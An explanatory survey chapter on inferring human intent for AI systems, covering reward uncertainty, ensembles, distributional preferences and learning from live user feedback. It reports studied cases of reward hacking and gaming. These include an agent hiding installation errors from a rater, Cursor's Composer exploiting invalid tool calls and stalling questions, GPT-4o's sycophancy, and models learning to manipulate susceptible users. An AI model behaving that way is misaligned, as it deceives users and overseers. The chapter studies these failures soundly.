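The robots avoided lava because they planned cautiously. Uncertainty alone would not have been enough. Suppose a policy $\pi$ will learn nothing more about $\theta$, and its current belief is $b(\theta)$. Its expected return over all possible intents is

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} \bar R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

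where

$$\bar R(s, a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s, a; \theta)$$

The two sides are equal because expectation is linear and because neither the policy's observations nor its actions depend on which $\theta$ is true. An uncertain robot therefore has the same best policy as a robot that is certain of the average reward function $\bar R$, so an observer could not tell them apart.

Suppose a risky path is worth $+2$ with probability 0.9 and $-10$ with probability 0.1, while a safe path is always worth 0.5. The risky path averages $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0.8$, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes it. The robot would make the same choice if it were sure the risky path was worth 0.8.

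The uncertainty can matter in two ways. The first is by making the planner cautious. A planner that judges each path by its worst case compares $-10$ with 0.5 and takes the safe path. It gets 0.3 less on average as a result, and it would make the same choice even if the chance of a loss were one in a million.

The other is later information. If the robot can ask which case holds, at a cost of 0.1, it takes the risky path when that is good and the safe path otherwise:

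$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 1.75$$

This is more than twice the average value of either path. The derivation no longer applies, because the robot's choice of path now depends on $\theta$ through the answer.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistance game in which the agent learns the true reward only after some time. Until then, the best policy trades off expected reward against the agent's ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. For example, if a robot will learn tomorrow whether some old papers matter, it has a reason to box them today instead of shredding them.

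A better belief can still improve a policy that maximizes expected reward, because it changes the average over possible rewards. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two learned reward functions that conflict because at least one rests on a wrong assumption, and recommends retreating to a broader range of possible rewards. But if the agent learns nothing further, the broader range affects its behavior only by changing that average.

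### Caution needs a fallback

Filan asked Hadfield-Menell why a robot should plan cautiously when the standard advice is to maximize expected utility. Hadfield-Menell answered that in the lava example, maximizing expected utility would lead to much the same behavior as following the stated reward. The robot's prior treats unfamiliar ground as equally likely to be good or bad, so the red patch could just as well be a magic carpet that leads straight to the gold. People know that bad surprises in the real world can be far worse than good surprises are good. If the prior included this asymmetry, maximizing expected reward would be enough. He sees caution as a way to get a similar effect without specifying such a prior exactly.

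The drawback is that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to doing better.

Caution also raises a technical problem that took Hadfield-Menell a long time to find. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change which behavior is best, so watching behavior cannot reveal the constant. But the constant can change which action has the best worst case. Suppose reward A gives 3 for going left and 0 for going right, while reward B gives 1 for left and 2 for right. The worst cases are 1 for left and 0 for right, so a cautious robot goes left. If we add 10 to both of A's values, left is still better under A, but the worst cases become 1 for left and 2 for right, so the robot goes right.

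The solution is to choose a reference point to which all the candidate rewards must assign the same value. If the reference point is the starting position, an unsure robot tends to stay put. If it is typical behavior from development, the robot tries to do something similar, which worked best in the lava tests. Uncertainty about the reward does not determine which reference point to use. As Hadfield-Menell put it on AXRP, "you have to say what to do in that case". For a chatbot, developers would have to decide whether the fallback is to refuse, ask a question or give a bland answer.

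### Several reward models instead of one

Large networks mostly learn from reward models instead of hand-written reward functions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general plan for this, in which the reward model and the agent learn at the same time. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Because the user keeps giving feedback, she can correct the reward model when the agent finds a flaw in it. Her corrections add later information about what she wants, but the agent still takes each score as given.

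When developers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, no such information arrives, so the derivation applies to the whole training run. The uncertainty can then affect the result only through caution.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting weights. If they disagree about a reply, at least some of them must be wrong. Training can then use a cautious score such as

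$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \mu - k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the ensemble's average, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $k$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose nine models give a reply $+2$ and the tenth gives it $-10$. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 3.6. A reply that all ten models score at 0.5 has no penalty, so it wins whenever $k$ is above about 0.083.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty into training, estimating it with ensembles or by prompting a language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a probability distribution over scores, then derives a single effective reward from it, either by Bayesian inference or by guarding against unfavorable distributions close to the estimated one. Existing training algorithms can use this reward without other changes.

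Plain averaging also has a benefit, because it cancels some errors. If each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance of the error by 45 percent, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. The errors that the models share matter more under reinforcement learning, which searches for replies with high scores and so tends to find those that all the models overrate. If all ten models give a bad reply a score of $+2$, their disagreement is zero, so the penalty for disagreement is also zero.

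*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles of evaluators hold up better when their members were pretrained separately than when they share a pretrained network and differ only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a network raises its score without doing what the developers intended, because all their members share some flaws.

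Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor guide to where its models are wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), by Gleave and Irving, used it to choose which comparisons people should label next, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors, partly because the models all came from one language model. For the same reason, an ensemble may be confident about features missing from its training data, as lava was in the inverse reward design example. Inverse reward design stays uncertain about lava because it keeps every reward that fits the development data, while an ensemble keeps only a few, which may all extrapolate in the same way.

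Another form of caution is to penalize a network for moving far from its starting behavior, which standard RLHF already does. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty while a reasoning model trains on stored data can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from its own new attempts. This happened when the new attempts were unlike the data that the reward models had learned from. Developers have assumed that a stronger penalty makes the later stage safer.

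### When raters want different things

Ensembles are meant to measure the uncertainty in a reward model that comes from having too little data. Ratings can also be uncertain evidence because people judge by different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions she was following.

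One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information is worth $-1$ to 80 percent of users and $+10$ to the other 20 percent. Its average value is $+1.2$, but 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include it.

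More ratings would not help, because if the information were worth only $+2$ to the low-income students, its average value would be $-0.4$ and the comparisons would look exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. They also proved that if the pairs are chosen evenly, standard reward models instead rank each reply by how often it beats the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. As in an election, a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

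Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of scores for each reply. In one version, reply $a$ has an average score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the model fits the comparisons with

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If half the raters love a reply and half hate it, it wins about half its comparisons against good and bad replies alike. No single score would produce that pattern, but a wide spread does.

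The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The reward models' training data did not indicate which standard applied. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious score is the one that the reply has a 99 percent chance of exceeding, according to the model's estimate.

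| Reward model | Ratings used | Prefers harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spread, using the cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The table shows a version that gives a probability to each of several possible scores. Learning the spread did not help by itself, and the model's average score was worse than the ordinary single score. All of the improvement came from caution, as the derivation suggests. The version with a mean and standard deviation improved less, from 30.5 to 20.3 percent.

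These figures describe reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot. Reinforcement learning might still find bad replies that get a high cautious score. The method also measures only disagreement, so the predicted spread can be narrow when all the raters miss the same problem. Cautious scoring is also biased when people's interests differ, since it favors replies that nobody strongly dislikes over replies that a minority badly needs.

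### When raters see only part of the work

A rater may know exactly what she wants and still give misleading ratings because she cannot see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth $-5$ if the log shows the errors and $-6$ if the agent hides them, because a hidden failure is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log shows no errors, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 percent chance that the agent never tried. She therefore values a log without errors at $-0.6$ and prefers it to an error message, so training rewards the agent for hiding its failures. She would prefer the error message only if she thought the chance of a hidden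 failure was above five in six.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent gets better ratings by making the person overestimate its work. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the agent does worse work in order to look better. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that standard RLHF can lead to these problems even with unlimited ratings. Suppose that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and that the policy she rates highest is not actually the best. Compared with a truly best policy that her ratings would undervalue, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

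A remedy in the spirit of inverse reward design is to account for what the rater could see. Given what she believes after seeing each log, a learner can use her ratings to infer the value of what really happened. The researchers tested this in four small cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy every time. The version that accounted for the rater's view chose the best policy in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

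Some of the evidence is missing however many ratings she gives. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values that log at 5, both cases could be worth 5, or one could be worth 105 and the other $-95$. Her ratings fit both possibilities, and under one of them the best policy is to suppress errors. This resembles the lava problem, except that there the designer never tested the outcome, and here the rater can't distinguish it.

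When no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. But real raters have different beliefs, and nobody knows what each one assumes when a log leaves something out. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones in which the rater sees everything, or letting the rater question the system about what it did.

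### What a comparison is evidence of

Even a truthful judge who sees everything can mislead a learner that misunderstands how she chooses. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the noisily rational human model applied to two options. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied what happens when developers use it to train a model that predicts physical outcomes. A judge sees two predictions and picks the one closer to what really happened. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the training loss is

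$$-\log \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + p(l)}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for each outcome. This treats winning as a sign that an outcome is probable, but an outcome can win just by being closer than its rival.

Suppose a pushed cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" when the cube lands on the right, because it is closer, and loses to "left" when the cube lands on the left. Each wins half the time, and the same is true of every other pair. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube never lands in the middle.

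In the experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it was not supposed to touch. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters had already learned to estimate the chance of an accident, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Bradley-Terry training on truthful comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. More comparisons did not fix this. The model ended up close to the Bradley-Terry optimum that Shi and colleagues had calculated before training.

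The comparisons contained the right information. Another copy of the model, trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood based on the judge's actual rule, put less than 1% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred. In the cube example, "left" beats "middle" only when the cube lands on the left, so a learner that knows the rule can work out the true probabilities.

When the robot kept its old safety threshold, the distortion made it wrongly reject about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent. Adjusting the threshold removed most of the loss, but required knowing the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. The loss was also much smaller when the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes, although about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced.

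These comparisons were about what happened rather than what anyone wanted, and the experiment used one small model and one judge, so the result doesn't show that chatbots trained on human preferences have the same problem to the same degree. It does show that the human model matters even when every answer is honest. Shi and colleagues could supply the correct model because they had written the judge's rule themselves, and they did not test a version that had to estimate it.

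## How could a system go on learning what people want after its first training?

Unlike Shi and colleagues, chatbot developers don't know what rule each user follows when judging a reply, but they can keep collecting evidence after release. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, for example, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, handles over 400 million requests a day for its code completion model. Whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion, she reveals something about what she wanted.

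### Where a correction can go

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, requests only a yes or no, and complains when the system answers with a whole sentence. The system can keep what it learns from her complaint in the current conversation, in a stored memory about her, or in the network's weights.

A system can learn what people want most quickly within a conversation. After a user complains, the network usually does better in its next reply, with no change to its weights. But the improvement goes away when the complaint is no longer in the text it reads, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out.

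A stored memory carries the lesson into later conversations as a note, such as "prefers one-word answers". If the product allows it, the user can read and delete the note. However, the note helps only that user, and the network still has to interpret it. Memory can also worsen a chatbot's flattery. OpenAI has seen this in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

A change to the weights lasts without taking up space in the conversation and affects everyone who uses the new version. It can also correct how the network interprets people. The assistant that misread reaching gestures only became more confident as it saw more of them, and retraining could give it a better model of people. But nobody can delete a single lesson from the weights.

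Developers also have to decide how widely a lesson applies. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, one message can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. If a user responds to a draft email with "Too long, and please use kilometers", the system has reason to shorten that email and perhaps to use metric units for that user from now on, but not to write shorter emails for everyone.

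### Learning from what users say next

The simplest way to keep updating the weights is to repeat RLHF. In 2022 Anthropic had crowd workers compare replies from its latest chatbots, and it updated the reward model and the chatbot about once a week. A reward model trained on an old chatbot's replies has had few examples as good as the new chatbot's best replies, so its scores for those replies are the least reliable, even though further training depends on them most. New comparisons supply the missing examples. Anthropic reported that the weekly rounds improved both its data and its models, but people had to make every comparison specially for training.

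Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use messages that people write anyway. Their method relies on the network's ability to understand a complaint once it has seen it:

1. The network writes a reply $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$.
2. The user writes her next message, $o$.
3. The same network reads the conversation again, this time with $o$ included as a future message that should guide the answer. It computes how probable each token of its old reply would now be.
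4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose in hindsight, and less likely if it fell.

The score for the $i$-th token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. Suppose the network answered "YES, water is wet." If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 50 to 60 percent, that token scores $+0.18$. If it lowers the probability of the comma from 60 to 6 percent, the comma scores $-2.3$. The network therefore learns to stop after "YES", which is more precise than learning that the whole reply was bad.

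The method depends on the instruction to treat the message as guidance. Without it, a network that predicts text would rate a long answer as more likely after seeing a complaint about length, because such a complaint is most likely to follow a long answer. The method uses the network's own understanding of what a complaint means as its human model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions about users and the network, the score for a whole reply equals the user's hidden reward for it, apart from a normalizing term.

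They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat that an earlier project had selected because users gave some kind of feedback in them. The conversations contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and for the same model trained on an equally large random sample of WildChat.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
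|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and programming prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, but the method required no ratings or reward model. It could also work better on a network's own conversations, since older chatbots had written the replies in these ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at the hard mathematics and programming prompts. Training it to imitate the logged replies instead halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. This makes sense, since the useful information was in what users wrote after the replies, and they had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of these conversations.

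The researchers also tested whether the method could adapt a network to one person. A simulated user wanted concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. A judge model preferred the adapted network's summaries to the original's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 percent after 200. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the network soon adapted to them. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones.

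For comparison, the researchers put a full description of the user's preferences in the original network's prompt, much as a perfect memory would. The retrained network did about as well, and sometimes better. So for simple preferences about style, changing the weights may have little advantage over putting a good description in the prompt. Its main benefit here is that nobody had to write the description. The same model also simulated the user and judged the results, and real people are less consistent.

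Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous reply. When a user got a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the scores were close to zero, so the network learned almost nothing from the exchange. But the method cannot distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to train the network into bad behavior. A network that reverses its style after a few hundred exchanges might become evasive or misleading if a user kept pushing for that. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's message, but did not test this.

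Some users correct a model's draft themselves. A developer could treat the edited text as an example to imitate, as the better half of a comparison with the original, or as a sign of how much work the original caused. Any of these approaches can mislead. Someone in a hurry may fix the date in a letter but leave a clumsy paragraph alone, so a model trained to imitate the edited letter would learn from the clumsy paragraph too. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzes several algorithms for learning from edits and concludes that none is always best. In its tests in two domains, a simple combination of them worked best.

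### Retraining a coding assistant every few hours

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. A bad suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

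$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The developers chose that threshold, in effect deciding that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones.

Training adjusts the weights $w$ in the direction

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model does and $R$ is the reward. The average is over actions of the current model. After an update, the old data describe a model that no longer exists, so Cursor has to release the new one to users before it can take the next step. A full cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours.

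The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) while being interrupted less often.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Learning from real programmers avoids the errors that a simulated user introduces. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it passes. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits remained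 in the code 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages. These effects are modest, but they were measured on people doing their own work, which is rare in experiments on learning intent.

Live rewards also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

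Composer learned to use the other loophole by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and when it asked a question there was no edit to judge. If a risky edit would earn $-0.1$ on average and a question earns 0, asking earns more however clear the request is. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Exercises with hidden tests have the opposite flaw, because a question counts as a failed attempt. Neither kind of reward measures what the assistant could do with the user's answer.

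Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in live use than in simulation, because people who need working code will notice. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model. That is a reasonable hope for broken tool calls, which annoy everyone, but less so for tricks that users enjoy.

### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

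OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation of how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

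A small change in weighting can be enough to make a system more flattering. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning then increases flattery on every prompt with scores like these.

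Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users in the trial liked the model. The trial was poor protection because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If people prefer flattery when they rate single replies, they are likely to prefer a flattering model in a short trial too.

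In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over bad behavior even if the numbers looked good. It announced these remedies within days of the withdrawal, too early to know how well they would work. Long-term satisfaction is a better target in principle, but it takes longer to measure. A user who quits her job on a chatbot's advice may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

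Flattery affected so many users that people noticed it within days. Experiments published in 2024 by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others suggest that worse behavior could be harder to detect. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

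Manipulating only susceptible users can raise a model's average rating. Suppose that everyone gives honest replies an average rating of 0.5, and that manipulation raises the rating to 1 for the 2 percent of users who are susceptible and lowers it to 0 for everyone else. A model that manipulates everyone averages 0.02, while one that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.51. A trial of the second model would show a slight improvement over honest replies, with no group giving lower ratings.

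Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, adding ordinary safety training and having another model filter out bad replies. Each helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the results don't show how often real products manipulate people, but they do show that the incentive to manipulate is strong enough for current training methods to produce models that do it.

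Laidlaw and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer assistance games. In their recipe for chatbots, the judge can penalize an assistant for fooling the simulated user only because someone wrote down the user's task. After release, nobody has a record of $\theta$, and approval is often the only evidence of it.

### Preferences that change between rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the human's intent to change in every round. Before play begins, nature fixes a sequence of preferences $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(T)}$. In round $t$ the human sees $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward.

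They measure success by assistance regret, which compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The policies in the first sum are chosen with hindsight, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of their reward that the pair has to match. The human's policy says what to do for each preference, and the assistant's says how to respond to each human action. Together, the two policies work like a code. For example, a cook might reach for the red pan when she wants soup and the blue one when she wants rice, and her helper fetches onions when he sees the red pan and a measuring cup when he sees the blue one. The code works just as well if her wishes change every day, so the helper has to learn what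 each pan means but doesn't have to predict what she will want.

The assistant can learn how to respond by using a separate learning program for each human action. When the cook takes the red pan, only the program for that action chooses a response and learns from the reward. The human's algorithm uses her past preferences to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player, and follows hers. It rarely changes these policies, so the assistant has time to learn its own by trial and error. The regret is provably small if the human's policies rarely change and the assistant adapts quickly after each change.

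With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, the best fraction that an efficient algorithm can guarantee under standard assumptions, the regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy through a sequence of actions, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

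The guarantees require a cooperative human who follows the algorithm, which is a demanding assumption. They also assume that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. OpenAI found that a thumbs-up is a poor substitute for the true reward, so a system that learns this way still needs a source of accurate scores, which the theory doesn't provide.

The preferences must also be independent of what happens during play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning optimal assistance has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Yet many real assistants, including news feeds, music apps and chatbots, influence the tastes they later serve.

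Suppose a music app has 100 sessions with a listener who likes jazz. Jazz recommendations are worth 0.6 per session to her. The app could instead spend ten sessions, worth 0.4 each, getting her used to pop, and then recommend pop worth 0.9 per session to her new taste. If each session is scored by her taste at the time, changing her taste yields $10 \times 0.4 + 90 \times 0.9 = 85$, while serving her existing taste yields 60. If the later pop sessions are instead scored by her original taste, and are worth only 0.2 each on that basis, the same plan yields $4 + 18 = 22$.

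An app that learns from ratings as they come in will tend to favor the first calculation, which creates an incentive to change her taste. But always judging by her original taste would be wrong too. Someone who takes a course in opera hopes that her preferences will change, and a good teacher should help them change. In 2024 Carroll and other colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

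Making a system plan less far ahead partly helps. If the music app counts only the next session, it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and keeps playing jazz. But a language tutor that counted only the next session would avoid dull exercises that the student needs. Planning less far ahead also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery.

### Helping without learning the goal

The methods described so far learn some representation of what people want, even if only in the weights. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, developed a helper that doesn't need one. They had in mind devices such as exoskeletons, which help people walk but usually can't measure how tiring the walking is.

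In the simplest version, the person controls one number, $h$, and the machine controls another, $m$. Both want to reduce a cost $c(h, m)$ that only the person knows. The machine keeps a guess, $\hat h$ and $\hat m$, at the best pair of actions, and ties its own action to hers:

$$m = \hat m + L(h - \hat h)$$

The machine holds still when $L = 0$, and when $L = 1$ it moves with the person so that she can steer it. It alternates between the two settings and uses where she settles to update its guess about what she wants.

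Suppose a person sets $h$ and a machine sets $m$, and the cost is $\frac{1}{2}h^2 + \frac{1}{2}m^2$, which is lowest when both are 0. The machine's initial guess is $\hat h = 0$ and $\hat m = 0.6$. While the machine holds $m$ still, the person's best choice is $h = 0$. When the machine instead changes $m$ by the same amount as she changes $h$, her best choice is $h = -0.3$, which brings $m$ down to 0.3. The machine uses 0.3 as its new guess for $m$. The next round brings $m$ to 0.15, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001, although the machine never had access to the cost function.

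The researchers tested this with 80 people, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. The circle's size showed the cost. Over ten rounds of two short trials each, the machine's guesses converged to the best pair of actions from eight starting points, closely matching the calculations. Another 60 people played versions in which one or both players controlled two numbers, and the results were similar.

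Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, extended the method to a much broader class of costs, and to a partner that is itself a reinforcement learning agent, which balances a pole on a cart together with the helper. In each round the helper commits to a rule like the one above and lets its partner adapt. On a poster about the work, Isa (2026) gives the guarantee as

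$$\mathbb{E}[f(z_k)] - f^* \le \rho^k \big(f(z_0) - f^*\big) + \varepsilon_\infty$$

Here $f(z_k)$ is the cost after $k$ rounds, $f^*$ is the lowest possible cost, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\rho$ is 0.8, ten rounds remove about 89 percent of the initial excess cost. The last term is a floor caused by randomness in the partner's behavior, and disappears if the partner is perfectly consistent. A helper that responds more strongly to its partner amplifies this noise and raises the floor.

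The proof assumes that the cost function is smooth, that it has no false low points where the pair could get stuck, and that the directions the helper tries suit its shape. It also assumes a partner who adapts sensibly to whatever the helper does. This last assumption is still a model of the human, so the method doesn't fully escape Ngo's objection, but it is weaker than assuming a formula for how people with each intent behave.

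The helper suits tasks that people can repeat and adjust smoothly, like walking. It has to try actions before it can learn from the response, so it is poorly suited to actions that are hard to undo, like deleting someone's files. Since it never learns what the goal is, it has nothing to carry over when the same person starts a different task. The experimenters also told the participants what to minimize, so the study doesn't show that the method finds what people want for themselves.

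### Rewards that adapt to feedback

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expect learning from experience to become far more important than learning from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so an agent trained on those ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences themselves. A person can still provide these, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good instead of rating the recipe.

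They illustrate what experience can add with AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. But most goals have no such checker. If a user says "improve my fitness", the agent must determine which measurements matter to her.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would then adjust the reward network. With $\eta$ for that network's weights and $F$ for the user's feedback, the proposal has two levels:

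$$\max_\eta\, F(\pi_\eta) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\eta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\eta(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The agent learns mostly at the lower level, from plentiful measurements. At the upper level, a small amount of feedback changes the agent's objective. This would automate part of the work of revising objectives that Hadfield-Menell described.

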